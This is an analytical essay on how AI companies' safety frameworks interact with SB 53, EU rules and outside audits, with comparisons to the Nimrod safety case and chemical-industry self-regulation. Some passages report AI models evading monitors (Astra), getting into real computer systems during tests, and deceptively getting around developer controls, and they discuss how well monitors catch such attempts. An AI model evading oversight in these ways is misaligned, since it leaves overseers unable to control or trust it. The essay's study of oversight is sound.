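Suppose three companies each take three days to review the conversations their misuse monitors flag. The first company's framework promises review within 24 hours, the second's promises it "promptly", and the third's sets no deadline. The first company has broken the law, and its logs prove it. To fine the second, California's Attorney General would have to persuade a court that three days isn't prompt. The third has broken no promise, though its monitoring is no better than the others'. A lawyer would therefore advise the first company to replace "within 24 hours" with "promptly".

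The fine alone hardly explains why a company would take this advice. Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue was running at nearly $20 billion, a rate at which the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Gallagher concludes that the penalty does little to deter companies from breaking their frameworks. If so, it also gives companies little reason to weaken those frameworks.

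Companies probably worry less about the fine than about a ruling that they broke a safety law, which could help people who sue them and might put off customers such as banks and governments. Each broken promise could also count as a separate violation.

The law doesn't stop a company from weakening its promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, commits the company to publishing any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore soften a clause on the first of the month, release a model on the tenth, and disclose the change on the thirtieth. A court might still hold OpenAI to the older text, because SB 53 requires the company to publish the framework it follows, but no court has had to decide this yet.

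Companies have reasons to keep some promises firm, because graders reward firm wording and employees and customers may too. A company could satisfy them by putting its firm promises in a voluntary policy, while putting its vaguer ones in the document it gives to regulators.

### A second document for regulators

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said this document would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be. OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. It describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as "designed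 to meet the baseline legal requirements" and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further.

Companies have ordinary reasons to keep their voluntary policies separate from the frameworks the law requires. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas Anthropic's voluntary policy uses the phrase for threats to human existence or the stability of the world. The EU also requires companies to consider risks that American law leaves out. A single document would have to satisfy every regulator's definitions. Lawyers might also resist including ambitious research goals in a document that could expose the company to fines, while the company may be willing to promise more in a separate, voluntary one.

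Gallagher sees an attempt to minimise legal commitments. The two companies' treatment of dangerous models gives some support to this view.

| Model's ability | Voluntary text | Text for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its first ones | It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, according to Gallagher |
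| OpenAI: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI won't deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk" |

OpenAI defines the dangerous ability in almost the same words in its voluntary and regulatory documents, but only the voluntary one requires a halt. The regulatory one allows "continued development" when the risk is acceptable, which implies some limit when it isn't, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The regulatory document also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released to the public. It covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get around human oversight.

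This difference mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might have the ability in the table. If the company had carried on as before, it would have broken its voluntary policy, but California would have had much weaker grounds to act. OpenAI's decision to tighten security is some evidence that a voluntary commitment can change what a company does without the threat of a fine, though the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI other reasons to tighten it.

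Companies' documents for regulators are sometimes broader than their voluntary policies. OpenAI's covers "harmful manipulation", as the EU Code requires, although its voluntary policy no longer covers persuasion. Anthropic's covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which its voluntary policy has dropped.

But covering a risk doesn't commit a company to much. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no capability tiers for it, and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It also says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside classified settings. The law has made these companies address more risks without making them say what they would do about each one.

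Different people also control revisions to OpenAI's two documents. The Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the voluntary one. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the one regulators use and decides which are necessary, and two boards review material changes. OpenAI says this second document is the public summary of a fuller framework for the EU, so the Commission may be able to see commitments that graders and journalists can't.

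### How company practice became the legal standard

AI companies' policies came before the law and, as Williams and Freund note, served as a foundation for SB 53, RAISE and the EU's rules. Edelman describes the opposite order in employment law, where employers' policies followed a vague statute.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that the most demanding bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

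Legislators also cut provisions from bills. New York's removed a ban on deploying high-risk models, an outside evaluation requirement and whistleblower protections from an early version of RAISE. California's added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. After SB 53 passed, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards its narrower disclosure rules. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the first law to pass becomes the benchmark for the rest. Illinois's SB 315 is an exception because it kept mandatory outside evaluation.

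This record fits legal endogeneity, but modest bills usually pass more easily than ambitious ones, and legislators may have copied company practice because nobody had a better method. CSIS attributes some of the losses to industry opposition. It says the laws are similar mainly because the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in most of the negotiations.

Edelman's theory also predicts that professionals will spread a standard form, and there are signs of this. METR (2025) released a safety framework template with example language and blanks for companies to fill in. The template draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's catalogue of common elements in existing policies. A company that uses it will produce a document that resembles its competitors' and covers what regulators expect. This could help both careful companies with few staff and companies that only want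 to look careful.

The last stage, in which officials accept a policy without examining whether it works, is harder to judge. The judges Edelman studied chose to defer to employers' policies. SB 53 builds in some deference, because the main question for a court is whether the company followed its framework, even if the framework is weak. The state can fine a company for failing to publish a compliant document, but it isn't clear whether it could fine one whose document mentions every topic and promises almost nothing. The EU Code fits the theory less well, since it sets minimum requirements and the Commission can examine how a company meets them.

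California's legislators also seem to have chosen this knowingly, whereas Edelman's judges mostly deferred out of habit. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks it is arguably a strength that the law isn't prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. It would be good evidence against the last stage if the Attorney General rejected a framework as too vague or the Commission made a signatory tighten one. An official closing a complaint after confirming that the framework existed would be evidence for it.

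### The case for writing existing practice into law

Supporters of SB 53 argue that a modest law is valuable because companies can drop voluntary promises. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, and later said the law ensures companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly later once models get more capable". The law still lets a company abandon a commitment openly, as Anthropic did eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, when it dropped its promise to pause. But a large developer can no longer withdraw its framework altogether or decline to publish one.

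The argument is strongest for duties that a company can't escape by redrafting its framework. California requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

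SB 53 also punishes certain false statements about catastrophic risk, which gives outsiders some protection that graders can't provide. A company could break the law by falsely claiming in a system card that it had completed a test, even if only its voluntary policy required the test.

Employees are the people most likely to know whether a company follows its framework. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 protects staff who work on risk if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. All employees in California are protected if they report that their employer has broken the law, including by violating the framework it published under SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

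Because of these protections, it matters more which document contains a promise. An engineer who reports a skipped test has clear protection if the test is in the framework for regulators. If the test is only in the voluntary policy, skipping it may not be illegal, and to be protected the engineer might have to show that the company had misled the public or broken another law. A second document can therefore weaken protection for staff who could reveal a breach, even if nobody intended it to.

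A law that leads companies to promise only what they will do would also make their frameworks more honest, which Williams and Freund valued in Anthropic's rewrite. But officials would then need a way to raise the standard over time, and SB 53 lets companies set most of the standard themselves.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a company for breaking its framework. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the best-known test of SB 53, has led to no known penalty. Gallagher wrote in spring 2026 that nobody was making companies follow their rules. The Commission has had enforcement powers over the Code only since August, and RAISE is not yet in force. It is too early to conclude that officials will accept whatever companies write, but companies also have no ruling on how precise a framework must be.

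A fine wouldn't necessarily keep a dangerous model off the market. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict the release of its Mythos model, as it did in April 2026. In June, the federal government did bar people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, but it used an export control directive rather than either of Anthropic's frameworks. That same month, a federal executive order created a voluntary way for companies to give the government early access to their models.

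### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported on a policy proposal in which the company asked for stronger government powers. Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless it enacted "a rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the measures the company had suggested. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and critics said the bill fell well short of that standard.

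The draft would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. It would instead have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

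Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. He objected that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. The draft also barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what made a model safe. Hashim did think the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were good.

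Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was an attempt to put the company's proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and that it left out some things the company wanted (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended court approval as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that officials never use that power. Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some possible harms would be permanent.

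Cimino also said the damage threshold came directly from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the figure. His defence illustrates the lock-in CSIS describes, since a compromise in one state had become the starting point for a national bill.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A week later he said that he had not read the draft bill and that the team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). By then the FRONTIER Act had changed too. Transformer reported in December that a revised version would leave stronger state laws in place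 and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

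## Audits and safety cases

Officials who want to know whether a company followed its framework need someone to examine more than the document. Military aviation has long had such reviews, and one failed badly in the case of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented it.

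### How the Nimrod safety case failed

Fuel had probably escaped and touched a pipe that carried very hot air from the engines. Fuel near a hot surface is a well-known fire hazard, and the pipe had been in the aircraft for decades.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005. Its staff went through the aircraft and listed the hazards they found. When BAE presented the work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE had not told its customer how much was unfinished.

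The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, and its staff supported the sign-off without properly reading BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod had left the project largely to a fairly junior manager. The team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed the danger from the hot pipe as "tolerable" without a sound basis.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures partly to a shared belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. Anyone who checked the file afterwards would have seen that the manufacturer, an independent adviser and the customer all agreed.

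Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. He recommended that they be short, easy to understand and written mainly by the people who use the equipment. He also called for an independent regulator of military aviation, which the government created in 2010. His review covers one accident, so it can't show how often safety cases fail.

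### Auditing the controls instead of the activity

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, gave a more general reason to distrust such checks in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't inspect everything a large organisation does, so they inspect its systems for controlling what it does. A hospital's auditor, for example, might confirm that it records and answers every complaint without finding out whether patients get better care. Power also argued that organisations adapt by producing whatever records auditors can check.

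Other accounting scholars objected that Power used "audit" for so many kinds of inspection and measurement that his claim became hard to test. The Nimrod case also suggests that checking controls can be worthwhile. An auditor who knew nothing about fuel pipes would have found the problem by counting the open hazards or asking QinetiQ's staff whether they had read the reports.

### Three questions for an auditor

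Stelling and colleagues point out that an audit can examine a company's procedure, its safeguards or its judgement of the risk. Each needs different evidence. A company's framework might involve all three, for example by promising to test its filters against requests for help with biological weapons before each release, and to release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Question | What the auditor needs | What the auditor might find |
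|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedure? | Dated test records, approvals and interviews with staff | The tests ended before the release, and the right executive approved the results |
| Do the safeguards work? | The model, the filters, and enough skill and time to attack them | A new technique gets past the filters in one attempt out of five |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Evidence of how much the model helps an attacker, and a standard set in advance | The company never decided how much risk it would accept |

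All three findings could be true of the same release, though an audit of the procedure would report only the first.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that independent reviewers assess whether companies comply with their frameworks. Homewood and colleagues expected these reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, though the reviews could leak sensitive information, cost money and damage reputations. The paper set out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for choosing the reviewer, the evidence, the method and the timing. It also considered what the reviewer should publish and how the findings should affect development and deployment.

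Their proposal mainly addresses the question about procedure, but how much a compliance review can check depends on the framework's wording. If a company promises that its filters will withstand 100 hours of expert attack, a reviewer has to find out whether they do, whereas a promise of "appropriate" filters may only let the reviewer confirm that somebody decided they were appropriate. A change in wording can therefore weaken an audit years later, even if the company's practice stays the same.

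### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Anthropic commits to two kinds of outside review in the July 2026 version of its policy. One is a yearly check of its procedures, which does not assess whether the safeguards work.

The other review covers Anthropic's Risk Reports. Reviewers assess the evidence and the reasoning, say where they disagree, and judge whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable. This is much closer to judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

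But the policy requires such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold without having to get it reviewed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body outside management, can still request a review in such a case.

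Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the trust's approval. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the full report, except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy bars them from disclosing confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

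The reviewers can't stop a release, because Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make that decision. The reports also aren't timed to model releases, so a model may be on sale long before a reviewer reads about it.

Anthropic has commissioned reviews before its policy required them, but on less independent terms. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic had the same power over a later review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). These reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

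A veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, because they know the company could block a harsh review. METR had one protection against this in the sabotage review. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never came out.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

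Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this kind of access. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outsiders have usually examined a model just before release, when some of the worst dangers could already have arisen inside the company. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model couldn't have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

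METR's new access soon led to a disagreement with Anthropic. On 5 November, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. This shows that informed outsiders can reach a different answer, but not that the internal pressure Karnofsky described affected Anthropic's result.

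The review came nearly four months after the date it concerned, so it was too late to affect decisions Anthropic made about those models in the summer.

METR also published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

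Redaction removed almost nothing from METR's earlier reviews, which Anthropic could have vetoed, but it removed most of the best evidence from this one. This makes sense because evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out. Readers now have to trust METR's judgment where they previously had to trust Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR is more independent. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge for themselves which one is right.

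Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay its own evaluator, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it some of the mixed motives of the consultants Krawiec describes.

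### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November the company announced narrower arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
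- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

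Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some researchers also said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

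The assessors can see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records, but only what OpenAI agrees each assessment needs. An assessor assigned to one training run can't follow a worrying sign into another run without permission. Within its assigned run, METR sets its own priorities.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

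Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a round of tests short to meet a launch date, and no document records the manager's reason. Under that last rule, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn what the engineer said. The rule does protect OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, which is a reasonable aim.

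| | Reviews required by Anthropic's policy | METR's team at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI, by agreement with each organisation |
| What does the reviewer see? | The nearly complete Risk Report, with answers to some questions | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Material selected for each assessment |
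| Who may redact? | Reviewers must leave out confidential information | Anthropic | OpenAI may request redactions under Apollo's terms |
| Can the reviewer delay a release? | No | No known power to do so | No known power to do so |

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI says the assessors' work will complement its safety cases, its approach to which it set out in September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but OpenAI is also applying them to training, when a model can already do damage inside the company.

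Apollo will assess four claims that together make up one such argument: that training did not reward models for undermining control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection. Suppose a model made ten attempts to get around its controls, and monitors had an independent 20 percent chance of catching each one. The monitors would have about an 11 percent chance of missing all ten. If they had a 90 percent chance of catching each attempt, they would almost certainly catch at least one. A clean record therefore means little until someone has measured how well the monitors work. This is a practical concern for OpenAI, given what it found about Astra's ability to evade monitors.

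A safety case makes these connections visible, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest one. Writing one takes a lot of work, and people who have spent months arguing that a model is safe may not want to discover that it isn't. Haddon-Cave preferred "risk cases" because of this problem. OpenAI could reduce it by asking a separate team to write the strongest case that each model is unsafe, and by setting the standard of proof before it sees the results.

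Someone must also be able to reject the argument. QinetiQ was nominally independent and could have objected, but didn't. OpenAI's assessors are probably much more willing to object, since several of them have publicly criticised AI companies' safety practices. But OpenAI's leaders still decide whether a model goes ahead.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 kept the kind of outside evaluation that California dropped, so the companies it covers can't rely only on their own accounts of their conduct.

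OpenAI based its June 2026 proposal for federal rules partly on the Illinois measure and the California and New York laws. Under the proposal, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were implementing their frameworks, internal controls and governance structures. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that such an audit tests whether a company complied with its own framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted version of the report with a regulator, who could check both.

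An audit that checks a company against its own framework is close to the kind Power criticised, which examines an organisation's controls instead of the activity they are supposed to control. It could still reveal that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, but a company that promised very little in its framework could pass every year.

OpenAI also proposed that a federal agency evaluate models before release. Khan notes that the agency could not block a release, and that the company could release the model if the agency missed a deadline. Khan thinks government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five leading developers to cover.

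### What the reviews have changed so far

Outside reviews have changed what companies write. METR sent Anthropic a draft review of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

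The remaining objections mostly called for new evidence. METR wanted Anthropic to investigate whether Opus 4.6 behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and to stop relying on a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous abilities. One of METR's recommendations for reducing risk was that Anthropic monitor nearly 100 percent of its internal coding work, up from 10 percent. Anthropic had enough time in six days to improve its argument, but not to do much of this work.

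METR returned to the survey in another *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that none expected it.

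Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with each of them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's review of the sabotage report had accepted that all five changed their answers, but METR later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it dropped this objection from an updated version of its review. It kept its finding that the report's evidence was inadequate.

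METR (2026) nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. In its sabotage review, METR similarly said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A record of public use is reasonable evidence about what a model can do, and METR treated it more carefully than the Nimrod's reviewers treated 30 years of flying. But that record doesn't exist before a release, when a review could do the most good.

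The clearest sign of a changed safeguard comes from METR (2026), which attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and gave the company a report. Anthropic has reportedly fixed some of the weaknesses METR found. Outsiders could confirm the fixes by repeating the attacks.

No outside review is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release. OpenAI's decisions to hold back models in 2026 followed its own tests and incidents. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 began after Anthropic had released the model, so they could not have delayed it. The embedded teams at both companies could raise concerns much earlier, but a company that changed its plans in response might not disclose the change, and the evaluators could need the company's permission to publish the evidence.

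## Telling substantive change from drafting change

Outsiders seldom see how a company decides to release a model, so they have to infer from the public record whether a framework affected the decision. The table compares the main AI cases. Some involve no revision, because a company can change its practice by applying a rule it already has.

| Case | What prompted it | Change in text | Change in practice | Cost to the company | Timing | Who outside could check |
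|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's insider footnote, May 2025 | A new argument about which thieves mattered | Excluded the best-placed employees | None known | None known | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Someone with access to its security systems |
| Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4, May 2025 | Inconclusive weapons tests | None needed | Filters, customer vetting, limits on data leaving its systems | Staff time, some customers' goodwill | Same day as the release | Anyone, for the filters; few people, for the security |
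| xAI's final framework, August 2025 | Replacement of a draft | Dropped cyber thresholds, added a limit on dishonesty | None known | None known | A month after Grok 4 | Anyone able to run the public tests |
| OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A clause that seemed to cover the model | None, but a narrower reading | Cyber safeguards added, disputed internal ones not required | Some inconvenience to customers | Same day as the release | California's Attorney General |
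| Google's Deep Think, February 2026 | A large gain in performance | None | Unclear | None known | Questions came after the release | Someone with Google's test dates |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Requirements it thought it could not meet alone | Dropped the promise to pause, added reports and goals | New reports, different staff priorities | Staff time | 2 weeks after it judged Opus 4.6 to be below a threshold | Outside reviewers, for the reports |
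| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | A finding of possible Critical ability, soon after an attack by other models | None, but a rewrite promised | Monitoring, isolated systems, paused projects | Computing, delayed research, perhaps some weeks of sales | 27 days before the release | Assessors, from November and within an agreed scope |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Bad behaviour in tests | None | Model withheld | A launch planned for October | Weeks before that launch | Anyone, for the decision; insiders, for the reason |

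"None known" means that no public evidence has appeared, which is weaker than evidence that nothing changed.

There is no sign that companies removed existing safeguards after loosening their frameworks' text or reading it narrowly. The changes in practice that took substantial resources mostly happened under text the company had written months earlier. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4 and OpenAI's controls on Astra both followed from existing rules, and both companies acted before their tests were conclusive. A grader who only compared successive versions of the frameworks would have missed these changes.

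The cases differ most in timing. Anthropic changed its insider footnote and its research threshold before either could delay a model, whereas OpenAI kept its rule for Critical models until after applying it. The cases also differ in whether outsiders can check them. Anyone can test a filter on a public model by attacking it, but the disputes about Anthropic's security, Google's tests and OpenAI's internal safeguards can only be settled with records that only the company involved holds.

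The table can't be used to estimate what share of revisions were only drafting, because its cases became known through a complaint or a company announcement. It would miss any team that followed or ignored its framework without public notice.

### Chemical companies that promised to pollute less

Researchers studying other industries have sometimes been able to measure conduct directly, both at firms that made a promise and at firms that didn't. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a programme the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started in October 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

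Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress each year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. AI companies' voluntary frameworks work in much the same way.

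King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used the emissions that factories must report to the federal government, from 1987 to 1996, a period that starts before the programme did. The sample covered 3,606 facilities from about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. Then they compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

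Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. One analysis found that they improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, found no significant difference, but it could detect an effect only at firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore called the evidence for slower improvement weak, but they were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster.

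The comparison with non-members was essential because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Someone who followed only the members would probably have seen pollution fall after they signed and credited the programme. In the firm-level estimates, the yearly rate of reduction after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 points among members.

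There are other ways to read these numbers. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared to pollute more at the start. The codes also covered accidents and worker safety, which the study did not measure. The programme may also have improved firms that had not joined, by leading campaigners to put more pressure on them. In that case, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits.

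AI has no equivalent of the emissions data, but a rough comparison between companies is still possible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had got into real computer systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. At that time, OpenAI's framework covered cyberattacks but Anthropic's no longer did, so a pause after such an incident is poor evidence that the company's framework caused it.

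### When firms keep such promises

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that earlier research had credited with making American nuclear plants safer. The institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to which it had twice passed its own assessments. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each firm does.

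Responsible Care later moved in this direction. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited this research, which had found that Responsible Care was not working, with a direct role in improving the programme.

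Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when organisations follow through on commitments to police themselves, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

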